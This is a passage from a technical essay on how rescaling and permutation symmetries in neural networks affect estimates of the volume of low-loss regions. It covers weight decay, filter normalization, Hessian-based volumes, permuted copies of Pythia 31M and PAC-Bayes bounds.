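√(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)),

where λ is the strength of the decay and β sets how long the algorithm averages past gradients. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, this is about 0.19° per step. Halving η and doubling λ leaves the angle unchanged but halves the length at which the weights settle. The length of a trained weight vector therefore reflects the training settings as well as the task.

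Li and Arora show even more clearly that the length of the weights is irrelevant. They proved that a network trained without weight decay, but with an exponentially increasing learning rate, can pass through exactly the same sequence of functions as one trained with weight decay. In their image classifier example, the learning rate rises by 48% per epoch and the weights grow exponentially, while in the equivalent run with weight decay their length stays roughly constant.

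Weight decay can still influence which cone training reaches. Li and Arora analysed a single layer with batch normalization and weight decay. When its weights settle into a narrow cone around the best direction, the gradient steps become too small to offset the decay. The weights shrink, the steps grow, and eventually one step moves the weights out of the cone. In this model, the direction keeps fluctuating by more than √(2ηλ) radians, or about 0.6° for η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005.

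In 2022, Kodryan and colleagues followed this up in deeper networks. They held the total length of the weights fixed and trained image classifiers at constant effective learning rates. Training converged at low rates, the loss fluctuated around a steady level at medium rates, and training was close to a random walk at high rates. Runs from the same starting point at different low rates reached minima that differed in sharpness and test accuracy, so the size of the cones alone does not determine where training ends.

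Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, measured sharpness after projecting the weights onto the unit sphere, which removes the effect of their length. They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent with weight decay keeps reducing this spherical sharpness after reaching low loss. In one experiment, an image classifier fitted all its training data after about 680 steps. Over about the next 47,000 steps, its spherical sharpness fell and its test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and accuracy later reached 84.3%. The effect disappeared without normalization or without weight decay. This partly supports the idea that training favours wide cones, but spherical sharpness measures curvature only in the direction where the loss curves most, while the angular fraction depends on all D − 1 directions.

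More recent work treats the length of the weights as a problem. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, show that strong weight decay can shrink scale-invariant weights below a critical length. Curvature grows as the inverse square of the length, so the steps then overshoot and the loss spikes. In a language model with 187 million weights, exempting the feedforward layers from decay made spikes rarer and lowered the loss. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, regard the length at which noise and decay balance as a harmful artifact, and add trainable factors so the network can learn its scale.

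*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on spheres by resetting each attention and feedforward matrix to its initial length after every step. With this method and the Muon training algorithm, models of up to 1.2 billion weights reached a loss that AdamW would have needed 20–30% more text to reach. Muon with ordinary weight decay saved only about 10% of the text at the largest size.

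### Where real networks break the invariance

Few networks are exactly scale-invariant in all their weights. The output layer usually has no normalization after it, so doubling its weights makes a classifier more confident. A sphere measurement on an ordinary network therefore covers only some of its weights. To study complete invariance, Kodryan and colleagues froze the output layer at random values and fixed every gain at 1 and every bias at 0.

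A trainable gain can also bring back the symmetry of the two-weight network. In many language models, the gain multiplies the normalized values before they enter a weight matrix. Wen and colleagues point out that multiplying the matrix by c and dividing the gain by c leaves the function unchanged. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) studies a simplified case with one output, in which each input has a weight and a gain that matter only through their product. Each pair has the same symmetry as the two-weight network, so its equivalent solutions form a hyperbola instead of a ray.

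When normalization comes before the matrix, the matrix's length also matters because the model adds the matrix's output to the outputs of earlier layers. Doubling one matrix increases its share of the sum. Wen and colleagues therefore describe many matrices in language models as only approximately scale-invariant. Query and key matrices are closer to exactly scale-invariant in models that normalize queries and keys after computing them.

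The formulas above also leave out a small constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a typical value of 0.00001, the constant reduces a normalized value by 0.0005% if the unit's input has a standard deviation of 1, by 5% if it is 0.01 and by 70% if it is 0.001. The low-loss region is therefore close to a cone far from the origin, but not near it. Its volume is still infinite, because the infinite part lies far from the origin. The constant also makes the loss well defined at the origin, so a penalized loss can have a minimum after all, but the position of that minimum depends on the constant's value.

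After training, batch normalization normally uses a stored mean and standard deviation instead of those of the current batch. Rescaling the weights without recomputing the stored values then changes the output, so a volume estimate made in this mode would not reflect the rescaling symmetry.

Little direct evidence shows how close language models come to exact invariance. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (Li, 2026) tested a small model by measuring the cosine of the angle between weights and gradient, which would be zero under exact invariance. Averaged over 24 matrices, the cosine was within a few thousandths of zero. But a random direction would typically have a cosine of one to three thousandths with matrices of this size, so the result is weak evidence of invariance. Rescaling each matrix and measuring the change in loss would be a more informative test.

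If only some of a network's weights are scale-invariant, one can measure those on spheres and use a prior for the rest. Applying weight normalization to the first weight of the two-weight network gives f(x) = w2(w1/|w1|)x, in which only the sign of w1 matters. With s = 0.2, the low-loss region around (1, 1) is the half-infinite strip where w1 is positive and w2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The "sphere" for w1 has just two points, +1 and −1, and the region contains one of them, so it covers 1/2 of the sphere. A standard Gaussian prior gives the interval for w2 a probability of 0.097, so the region's measure is 0.048. With a standard deviation of 10, the measure would be 0.008, because w2 is not scale-invariant and its measure still depends on the width of the prior.

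## What rescaling does to finite estimates of local volume

Researchers who measure the volume of the low-loss region around a trained ReLU network usually get a finite number even though the volume is infinite, because they measure along straight lines, which soon leave the curved orbits of rescaling. In the two-weight network, the tangent to the hyperbola at (1, 1) consists of the points (1 + t, 1 − t). The product of the weights on this line is 1 − t², so for s = 0.2 the line leaves the low-loss strip at t ≈ 0.45.

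An estimate of local volume should be the same for every weight vector in the orbit if it is meant to measure a property of the function. Whether it is the same depends on the architecture and the estimation method.

### Star-shaped volume

Fan and colleagues calculated the star-shaped area of the two-weight strip not only at (1, 1) but at every solution (b, 1/b) with b > 0. At (3, 1/3), the reachable part of the strip is three times as long as at (1, 1) and a third as high. In general b cancels out of the integral, which leaves

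2√(2s(1 + s)) + 2s ln((1 + p)/(1 − p)) − (1 − s) ln((1 + q)/(1 − q)),

where p = √(s/(1 + s)) and q = √(2s/(1 + s)). The area of about 0.68 for s = 0.2 is therefore the same at every solution on the branch. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that local volume is more robust to rescaling than flatness measures based on curvature, but they leave open whether the result holds in higher dimensions.

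Rescaling preserves the volume of the star-shaped region around a solution only when the rescaled incoming and outgoing weights are equal in number. For a fixed α, the rescaling T_α is linear, so it maps the line segment from a solution θ to a point θ′ onto the segment from T_α(θ) to T_α(θ′). The loss is the same at corresponding points, so if one segment stays inside the low-loss region, the other does too. T_α therefore maps the star-shaped region around θ onto the one around T_α(θ). With n1 incoming and n2 outgoing weights, this multiplies the volume by the Jacobian factor α^(n1 − n2), which is 1 in the two-weight network.

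For a unit with 784 incoming weights, 10 outgoing weights and no bias, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the star-shaped volume by 2^774, or about 10^233. Multiplying the query matrix of an ordinary attention head by a factor and dividing the key matrix by the same factor leaves the volume unchanged, because the two matrices are the same size.

When n1 and n2 differ, rescaling can give a finite star-shaped volume any positive value. Rescaling one of two solutions can therefore reverse their ranking by volume without changing either function. The rescaling need not be large. In the digit classifier with 100 hidden units, multiplying the first layer by 1.35 and dividing the second by 1.35 changes the volume by about 10,000 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues estimated that the volumes of good and bad solutions on their house-number task differ by at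 least that much.

### What random directions miss

Volume estimates from random directions can change along an orbit even when the true volume does not. Suppose the region around a solution is a 1,000-dimensional ball, with 500 dimensions for incoming weights and 500 for outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones doubles 500 of the ball's axes and halves the other 500, so the volume stays the same. But a random direction has a component along nearly every axis, and the short axes determine where it leaves the region. This typically happens at 0.69 times the original radius, which implies a volume about 10^164 times too small. Even the largest estimate from 3,000 random directions would be about 10^134 times too small.

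Scherlis and Belrose found that a volume estimate from a realistic number of random directions is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too small. They explain that an ellipsoid's volume depends on the geometric mean of its radii, but the squared distance from its center to its surface in a typical random direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii, which is never larger than their geometric mean. Averaging over all directions would still give the right volume, but rare long directions contribute almost all of it.

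Sampling flatter directions more often, and correcting for the uneven sampling, reduces this error. One version moves each weight in inverse proportion to the square root of the curvature along that weight. Rescaling the network then rescales the sampled directions in the same way, so the estimate changes by a factor of exactly α^(n1 − n2), as the true star-shaped volume does. In practice, a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero makes this property approximate. This sampling fixes the error that rescaling adds to the estimate, but the volume itself still depends on the rescaling.

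### The Hessian ellipsoid

One can also estimate the volume from the curvature at the solution, without following any lines. The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If the weights move a small distance δ from a minimum, the loss rises by about ½δᵀHδ. The weights for which this rise is at most ε form an ellipsoid. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, calculate its volume by transforming it into a unit ball:

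(2ε)^(n/2) Vₙ / √(det H),

where n is the number of weights, Vₙ is the volume of the n-dimensional unit ball, and det H is the product of the eigenvalues.

Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling divides the Hessian's rows and columns for the incoming weights by α and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by α. If the Hessian's determinant is positive, the ellipsoid's volume is therefore multiplied by α^(n1 − n2), the same factor as for the star-shaped volume.

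At a minimum of a ReLU network, however, the determinant is zero because the loss is constant along the orbit and so has no curvature in that direction. The formula therefore gives an infinite volume. The star-shaped volume can still be finite, because higher-order terms that the formula ignores can raise the loss along a straight line. On the line (1 + t, 1 − t), for example, the loss (w1 w2 − 1)² equals t⁴. Its second derivative is zero at t = 0, but the loss still grows with distance from that point until the line leaves the region.

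Sareen and colleagues deal with zero eigenvalues by using the pseudo-determinant, the product of only the positive eigenvalues. It measures the region's size perpendicular to the flat directions. In the two-weight example, the eigenvalues at (b, 1/b) are 0 and 2(b² + 1/b²), so the pseudo-determinant is 4 at (1, 1) and about 18.2 at (3, 1/3). For s = 0.2, the strip is 0.28 wide at the first point and 0.13 wide at the second. The result therefore depends on the representative, the weight vector that stands for the whole orbit.

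The pseudo-determinant gives only the strip's width, which is smaller at (3, 1/3), but a given rescaling also moves a point farther along the orbit there. Between b and b + db, the strip's width times the hyperbola's length is 2s db/b, and adding up these pieces gives the strip's area exactly.

Sareen and colleagues apply the pseudo-determinant mainly to another symmetry, in which a wider network replaces one hidden unit with two copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, an even split leaves the pseudo-determinant unchanged, but a 90/10 split multiplies it by 1.64. When they estimate the probability of starting training near a minimum, they integrate over all the splits instead of choosing one. This calculation assumes that the original network's Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. The assumption can hold for activations such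 as the sigmoid, but with ReLU it fails whenever a hidden unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, because of the rescaling symmetry.

Adding a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue makes the determinant positive, but the result still depends on which of the equivalent weight settings is used. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) studies this problem in a method that estimates a network's uncertainty by approximating the distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian centered on the trained weights. Here λ is the precision, or inverse variance, of the prior. Users often choose λ by maximizing an estimate of the training data's probability, and the determinant appears in that estimate.

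Pal and Rai work out the case f(x) = c max(0, ax) with positive inputs. When the sum of the squared inputs equals the noise variance, their formula gives λ = 0.41 at a = c = 1 but λ = 0.11 at a = 3 and c = 1/3. Both settings give the same predictions, but the method assigns them different uncertainties. Pal and Rai fix this by rescaling the network to a standard representative, such as one that balances the sizes of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, before calculating the determinant.

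*Symmetry Constraints Regularize Neural Quantum State Learning* (2026) also uses the determinant over positive eigenvalues, but for networks that represent quantum states, and it measures distance with the Fubini–Study metric. In this metric, distance depends on how much the state changes, not on how far the weights move. The equivalent for the two-weight network would be to measure distance by the change in the product w1 w2, which would make the curvature 2 at every solution.

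### Straight orbits in normalized networks

For scale-invariant weights, the orbits are rays from the origin, so some straight lines from the solution never leave the low-loss region. In the cone with 1,000 weights and a half-angle of 30°, for example, a line that starts on the axis stays inside forever if its direction is within 30° of the axis direction. The star-shaped volume is therefore infinite.

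Random sampling would almost never find such a line, because they make up only about 2.7 × 10^−303 of all directions. A typical random direction is nearly perpendicular to the axis and leaves the cone at a distance of about 0.58 times the length of the weight vector. The estimate is therefore finite although the true volume is infinite, and it depends on the length of the weight vector, which has no effect on the function. Doubling the weights doubles every measured distance and multiplies the estimate by 2^1,000, or about 10^301.

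Dinh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about curvature. Rescaling scale-invariant weights multiplies all their nonzero curvatures by the same factor, so every minimum is equivalent to arbitrarily sharp and arbitrarily flat ones. ReLU rescaling instead lowers the curvature of some weights and raises that of others.

In a large network, a small difference in the length of the weight vector can distort a comparison of volume estimates. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 269,722 weights. If all the weights in such a network were scale-invariant, increasing the vector's length by 9% would multiply an uncorrected volume estimate by about 10^10,000.

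### Filter normalization as a partial correction

One way to correct for the size of the weights is to measure perturbations relative to that size. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) introduced filter normalization for this purpose. A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel in a convolutional layer, or one unit's incoming weights in a fully connected layer. The method draws a random direction and rescales each of its filters to the length of the corresponding filter in the trained network.

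"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" introduced filter normalization because weight size had made comparisons of sharpness misleading. In its experiments, an image classifier with batch normalization was trained using batches of either 128 or 8,192 images. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch solution sharp. With weight decay, their apparent sharpness reversed, although small batches gave better test accuracy both times. Small batches mean more training steps per epoch, so weight decay had shrunk those weights more. Smaller weights look more sensitive to a perturbation of fixed size. After filter normalization, the differences in sharpness were much smaller and matched the differences in test error.

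Fan and colleagues use a variant for volumes, in which they multiply each weight's random perturbation by the length of its filter. They do not multiply it by the size of the weight itself because, in a unit with incoming weights 1, 1 and 0, the third weight would never move, and the low-loss region would seem to extend without limit in that direction.

Filter normalization removes the effect of rescaling a whole layer if distances are measured in these relative units. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α scales the region and the perturbations by the same factor in each layer, so the factor α^(n1 − n2) cancels. The method also removes the effect of the length of each unit's weight vector when batch normalization makes the network's output independent of that length.

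Filter normalization does not fully correct for rescaling a single ReLU unit, because that unit's outgoing weights belong to several filters in the next layer, each of which also contains weights from other units. Suppose a unit in the next layer has incoming weights (1, 1). Filter normalization sets the perturbation scale for both weights to the filter's length, 1.41. Doubling the incoming weights of the first hidden unit and halving its outgoing weights changes this filter to (0.5, 1), with length 1.12. To match the rescaling, the perturbation scale should fall to 0.71 for the first weight and stay at 1.41 for the second, but filter normalization gives 1.12 for both.

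*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that layer outputs in some networks still grow uncontrollably along filter-normalized directions, because limiting the size of weight changes does not limit their effect on the outputs.

### Do the distortions change the rankings?

Fan and colleagues acknowledge the problems with these estimates but argue that the errors do not matter if they are smaller than the differences between solutions. Some of their results support this. They trained networks on different amounts of MNIST data and measured each one's volume on its own training set. For every tenfold increase in data, the longest distance to the boundary fell by about 34% with filter normalization and about 18% without it. Results varied more from run to run without filter normalization, but the trends were the same. Using 50 random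 directions instead of 500 did not change the trends either.

The size of the effect was much less stable than its direction. The network had about 235,000 weights, so these percentages correspond to volume changes of roughly 43,000 and 20,000 orders of magnitude. How the perturbations were scaled therefore accounts for more than half of the larger figure. On two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, changing the random seed changed the volume about as much as changing the amount of training data did, so the argument from large differences does not apply to them.

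Even a large difference in estimated volume could come from rescaling if the compared networks distribute weight size differently between their layers. In the MNIST network, multiplying the first layer by about 1.32 and dividing the second by the same factor would cancel a gap of 20,000 orders of magnitude. Trained networks may usually be closer to balance than that, as the transformers examined in *Same Function, Different Gradients* were. But the experiment with batch sizes shows that training settings can change weight sizes systematically, and averaging over random seeds would not remove that bias.

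One could directly test whether rescaling explains the gap in volume between good and bad solutions by rescaling each trained network at random and measuring its volume again. The rescaling factors should be as large as the differences in layer balance between the networks being compared. If the resulting spread in volume were much smaller than the gap, rescaling could not explain it. One could also rescale every network so that its layers are balanced and check whether the ranking by volume stays the same. This second test needs no new measurements for the star-shaped volume, because the correction is a known power of each rescaling factor.

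For some purposes, though, a measure should depend on the representative. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the dynamics of SGD depend on the actual Hessian at the current weights, not on a rescaling-invariant measure. The two-weight network has steeper curvature at (3, 1/3) than at (1, 1), so a learning rate that works at (1, 1) can be too large at (3, 1/3). A local measurement at the current weights can therefore help predict the next steps of training, even if it cannot rank the functions.

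## Permutations: how many copies a solution has and when the number matters

Reordering the units of a hidden layer produces more solutions, each surrounded by the same volume as the original, whereas rescaling can change the volume measured around a solution. Whether to count the reordered copies depends on what is being compared and on whether the copies lie in separate low-loss regions.

### Counting the copies

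Suppose a hidden layer has three distinct units, each with its own incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the three units' contributions, so swapping all the parameters of two units moves the network to a different point in weight space but leaves the sum the same. The three units can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so weight space contains six copies of the solution. A layer of m distinct units gives m! copies.

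In a deeper network, the units in each hidden layer can take any order independently of the other layers, so the numbers of orderings multiply. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) gives the total as (n!)^(d−1) for d − 1 hidden layers of n units each. The inputs and outputs keep their order because each one has a fixed meaning, such as the value of a particular pixel.

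Each of the m tanh units in a layer can also flip sign independently, which gives 2^m m! copies, or 3.7 billion for ten units. The two-weight network has only one hidden unit, so it has no units to reorder, and its sign flip gives the two copies (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Reordering units moves weights and flipping changes their signs, but neither changes the size of any weight. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) showed that all the copies of a tanh network's best weight vector therefore lie on one sphere around the origin. The regions around the copies have the same Lebesgue volume and star-shaped local volume. They also have the same probability under a Gaussian prior if the prior treats all units in a layer alike, as the usual initializations do, so it does not matter which copy one measures.

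A solution has fewer copies if some of its units are identical, because swapping two identical units changes no weights. If k of the m units are identical and the rest are distinct, the solution has m!/k! distinct copies. Five distinct units give 120 copies, but if two of them are identical, there are only 60. For this reason, Brea and colleagues assume that all units are distinct at a minimum of the loss.

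Chen and colleagues used the symmetries to reduce the space that a training algorithm has to search, since it needs to find only one copy of a solution. They derived simple inequalities that define minimal search sets, in the shape of a wedge and a cone. For example, one could require the biases in a tanh layer to be nonnegative and to increase from the first unit to the last. Every solution has a copy that meets these conditions, because sign flips can make any negative bias positive and reordering can sort the biases. With two units, the condition 0 ≤ b1 ≤ b2 selects a 45° wedge, which is 1/8 of the plane of biases and contains one of the 2² × 2! = 8 copies of a typical solution. With ten units, the search set is one 3.7-billionth of the space.

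### The number of copies of Pythia 31M

Scherlis and Belrose's probability for Pythia 31M, about one in 10^360,000,000, covers only one star-shaped neighbourhood around the trained weights. The chance of drawing any of the model's permuted copies is higher, by a factor of at most the number of copies.

That number follows from the model's shape. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* lists Pythia 31M with 6 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, vectors of 256 coordinates passing between layers, and 30,494,720 weights in total. A copy of the model's configuration file, *pythia-31m (fp32)*, gives 1,024 units in each feedforward layer. The two sources are consistent, since a model with these dimensions has exactly the 4,739,072 weights outside the embeddings that EleutherAI reports. The feedforward units use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that lacks the sign-flip symmetry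 of tanh, so only reorderings count.

| What one can reorder | Number of orders | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 feedforward units in each of 6 layers | (1,024!)⁶ | 15,838 |
| 8 attention heads in each of 6 layers | (8!)⁶ | 28 |
| 256 coordinates of the vectors between layers | 256! | 507 |
| All together | | 16,373 |

Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them, so the last kind of reordering has to be the same throughout the model, and 256! appears only once.

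A Pythia 31M solution has roughly 10^16,000 copies. Counting all of them would change the exponent of the probability from −360,000,000 to about −359,984,000, or by less than 0.005%. The published exponent is rounded to 3.6 × 10⁸, which could hide a difference about 300 times as large.

The choice of cutoff matters far more than the number of copies. Scherlis and Belrose count a network as close to the trained one if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is less than 0.01 nats. They found that the volume grows roughly as this cutoff to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. With 30 million weights, raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.010025, or making the neighbourhood 0.12% wider in every direction, would increase the volume as much as counting every copy of the model.

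The effect is so small because each unit has many weights. The logarithm of m! grows roughly like m log m, while the number of weights grows like m times the number of weights per unit. Permutations matter more in networks whose units have few weights. For example, a network with one input, one output and 1,000 hidden units has about 3,000 weights, because each hidden unit has one incoming weight, one bias and one outgoing weight. Its hidden units can be ordered in about 10^2,568 ways. The region would have to be about seven times as wide in every direction for its volume to grow by the same factor.

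### When the factor cancels

If two solutions of the same architecture each have a full set of non-overlapping copies, counting the copies multiplies both volumes by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Most tests of the volume hypothesis fall under this case. Huang and colleagues, for instance, compared good and bad solutions of the same network, so permutations could affect their result only if the two kinds had different numbers of distinct copies.

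The factor does not cancel in a comparison between networks of different widths. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 orderings and a layer of 200 has about 10^375, so counting copies favours the wider network by a factor of about 10^217.

This problem arose early in Bayesian model comparison. The evidence for an architecture is the probability it gives to the training data, averaged over all weights drawn from the prior. A common way to estimate it is to find one good weight vector, approximate the peak around it with a Gaussian and calculate the volume under that peak. But the average covers all of weight space, including the other copies of the peak. In the early 1990s, David MacKay corrected for this in tanh networks by multiplying one peak's contribution by 2^m m!.

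For 10 hidden units the correction factor is 3.7 × 10⁹, and for 20 it is 2.6 × 10²⁴. Correcting both networks therefore shifts the comparison toward the larger one by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁴, or 34 nats. If the uncorrected evidence favoured the smaller network by 20 nats, the correction would reverse the result. The shift is fair because the larger network's prior is spread over more copies, so a calculation around one peak misses a larger share of the total. An estimate that samples from the whole prior needs no correction, because it already includes every copy.

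Solutions of the same architecture can also differ in their number of copies. Suppose one solution of the digit classifier uses each of its 100 hidden units differently, while another has 50 units that are inactive on every training image. The weights of the inactive units can vary freely within a large range, and swapping two of these units maps the low-loss region onto itself. The second region therefore has fewer distinct copies by a factor of 50!, or about 64 orders of magnitude.

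The second solution probably still occupies more volume in total. Its 50 inactive units have 39,700 weights between them, and a range just 0.4% wider for each weight than in the first solution would be enough to make up for the missing copies. The weights of inactive units can vary far more than that. If the units had only a few weights each, the missing copies would be harder to make up for.

### Whether the copies are separate regions

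Multiplying by the number of copies gives the right total only if the copies do not overlap. All copies of a neighbourhood have the same probability p under the prior, and the total probability of disjoint copies cannot exceed 1, so if N copies are disjoint, p is at most 1/N. For a layer of ten tanh units, a neighbourhood with a probability above 1 in 3.7 billion must overlap with at least one of its copies. The estimate for Pythia 31M is far below the 1/N limit, so its copies may or may not overlap.

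Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use an example with only two numbers to swap. Their loss is

ln(1 + ½[(w1 + w2 − 3)² + (w1 w2 − 2)²]).

The loss is zero at (1, 2) and (2, 1), and swapping w1 and w2 turns one minimum into the other. Any path between them must cross the diagonal w1 = w2, where the lowest loss is about 0.0098, at (1.44, 1.44). For margins below this value, the minima lie in two separate regions of equal area, so doubling the area of one gives the total. For larger margins, both minima lie in the same region, so doubling its area counts everything twice.

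Star-shaped regions around different minima can overlap. The straight line from (1, 2) to (2, 1) passes through (1.5, 1.5), where the loss is 0.031, so with a margin of 0.02 neither minimum's star-shaped region contains the other minimum. But both regions contain the low point on the diagonal, so doubling the area of one gives more than the area the two cover together.

Brea and colleagues looked for similar crossings in neural networks. Starting from a minimum, they reduced the distance between two units' incoming weight vectors in small steps, and after each step they minimized the loss over all the other weights. When the vectors coincide, both units compute the same function. Outgoing weight can then be moved from one unit to the other without changing the loss until the two units are identical, which Brea and colleagues call a permutation point. Swapping the units there changes nothing,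 and retracing the path with the units exchanged leads to the other copy of the minimum.

They also proved that every ordering of the layer can be reached from a single permutation point at constant loss. Once two units compute the same thing, one can take over all the outgoing weight and leave the other silent. The silent unit's incoming weights can then change freely until they match those of a third unit. It then takes over the third unit's outgoing weight, leaving that unit silent. Repeating these steps reorders the units, much as the one empty space in a sliding-tile puzzle allows the tiles to be rearranged.

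The loss along these constant-loss paths equals the loss at the permutation point. This is generally higher than the loss at the minimum, because a network at a permutation point computes a function that a network with one fewer unit could also compute. The loss also depends on which pair of units merges. In a network with five hidden units, merging units 1 and 3 led to the same loss as merging units 3 and 4, while merging units 2 and 5 led to a higher one. All orderings of a layer lie in one low-loss region if the margin exceeds the highest loss on the path to the lowest-loss permutation point. That highest loss need not occur at the permutation point itself.

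Şimşek and colleagues start from a network of minimal width, meaning that it can reach zero loss but no narrower network can. They assume that its solution is unique except for the order of units within each hidden layer. With hidden layers of r1, r2, … units, the network then has r1! r2! … isolated minima, which are reordered copies of one solution. Adding one unit to each hidden layer joins these copies into a single connected set of zero-loss points.

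The path connecting two orderings has three straight segments. Suppose unit A contributes to the output and unit B has outgoing weights of zero. First, B's incoming weights change until they equal A's. Next, A's outgoing weights move to B. Finally, A, whose outgoing weights are now zero, takes the incoming weights that B had at the start. A and B have then swapped places, and the network has computed the same function throughout.

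A minimal network with one hidden layer of four units has 24 isolated minima. With a fifth unit, the formula of Şimşek and colleagues gives 360 flat pieces, all connected to one another. They exclude ReLU from the exact count because rescaling adds further solutions, but the paths connecting the pieces exist for any activation function. These connections don't make the solutions easy to find. In their experiments, networks with five units reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starting points, while networks with 45 units did so consistently.

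A spare unit also makes the Lebesgue volume infinite in tanh networks, which have no rescaling symmetry. A tanh unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, so if its outgoing weights are small enough, it hardly affects the loss, whatever its incoming weights are. The low-loss region then extends without limit in the directions of those incoming weights, so multiplying its volume by m! is meaningless.

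In linear networks, continuous symmetries join many of the copies even without a spare unit. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, counted the connected pieces of the zero-loss set for linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. A network with l layers has 2^(l−1) pieces, whatever its width. With two layers and a width of 1, the two pieces are the branches of the hyperbola w1 w2 = 1. If the width is 100 instead, its hidden units can be ordered in about 10^158 ways, but there are still two pieces, each containing half of the orderings.

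The two pieces differ in the sign of the first matrix's determinant. Any path between them must pass through a matrix with determinant zero, which cannot fit the data. In the two-weight network, the lowest-loss path between the pieces goes through the origin, where the output is always zero and the loss is 1. The strips around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are therefore separate for every margin below 1 and join at a margin of 1.

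Architecture also affects the number of pieces. In a three-layer network with one weight per layer, zero loss requires w1 w2 w3 = 1. Any nonzero w1 and w2 determine w3, so the solutions form four pieces, one for each quadrant of the (w1, w2) plane. Zhao and colleagues add a skip connection, which carries the input past the first two layers, so the condition becomes w3(w1 w2 + 1) = 1. Every pair (w1, w2) now determines w3 except those on the curve w1 w2 = −1. The curve's two branches divide the plane into three regions, so the solutions form three pieces.

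These results partly contradict the online notebook entry *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), which says equivalent weights probably form many permuted copies of one continuous set. That is true of typical orbits in ReLU networks, because positive rescaling cannot turn one unit into another. In wide linear networks, however, there are far fewer continuous sets than permuted copies, so each set contains many copies.

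The correct multiplier is the number of distinct regions, which is the number of symmetries divided by the number that map the region onto itself. If a low-loss region contains every permuted copy of its solutions, every permutation maps it onto itself and the multiplier is 1. Multiplying its volume by m! would then count the same weights m! times.

Star-shaped estimates need a different rule because the regions around different copies can overlap without being identical. Together, the N regions cover at least the volume of one region and at most N times that volume. For Pythia 31M, these bounds differ by about 16,000 in an exponent of 360 million, so the choice between them hardly matters.

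### Permutations in a generalization bound

Permutations can matter much more when the measured quantity is small. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated guaranteed upper limits on the test error of networks that sort handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a network whose weights are drawn afresh from a distribution Q for each prediction. The bound compares Q with a prior P, fixed before seeing the training data:

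KL(ê ‖ e) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Here ê is the average error on the n training examples and e is the expected error on new ones. The left side measures how far apart these two error rates are, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The term KL(Q ‖ P) acts as a negative log volume, because it is small if Q covers a large part of the prior.

If Q covers the region around only one copy of a solution, one can replace it with an equal mixture of Q and all its permuted versions. This mixture makes the same errors as Q because each version computes the same functions. Dziugaite and Roy proved that, if reordering the units does not change the prior, the mixture's KL divergence from the prior is never larger than Q's. The reduction is at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries, which is ln(m!) for one hidden layer of m units. It reaches this limit only if the permuted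 versions of Q do not overlap.

Calculating the reduction for so many permutations seemed intractable, so they centered the prior on the network's random initial weights instead of using the mixture. Random initialization makes the units different, and if training mostly preserves these differences, the solution lies near the initial weights and the prior does not need to cover the other orderings. This prior gave much better bounds than one centered on zero.

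The logarithm of the number of orderings can be compared with the KL divergences they obtained:

| Units in each hidden layer | KL divergence (nats) | Log of the number of orderings (nats) | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5,144 | 3,242 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 5,977 | 7,313 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 5,791 | 2,830 | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 6,534 | 6,485 | 18.6% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 8,558 | 14,625 | 22.3% |
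| 600, 600, 600 | 7,861 | 9,727 | 20.1% |

In three of the six networks, the logarithm is larger than the KL divergence. This would be impossible with a prior that gives all orderings equal probability, unless the permuted versions of Q overlapped. Such a prior gives each of N disjoint copies at most 1/N of its probability, so the KL divergence for a Q confined to one copy is at least ln N nats. A prior centered on the initial weights can give a smaller divergence, which helps to explain why it did so much better.

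One cannot subtract the logarithm from the KL divergences in the table, because the reduction applies only to a prior that is the same for all orderings. If this subtraction were valid, taking 3,242 nats from the first network's 5,144 would lower its bound from 16.1% to about 9.5%. The network's measured test error was about 3.4%.

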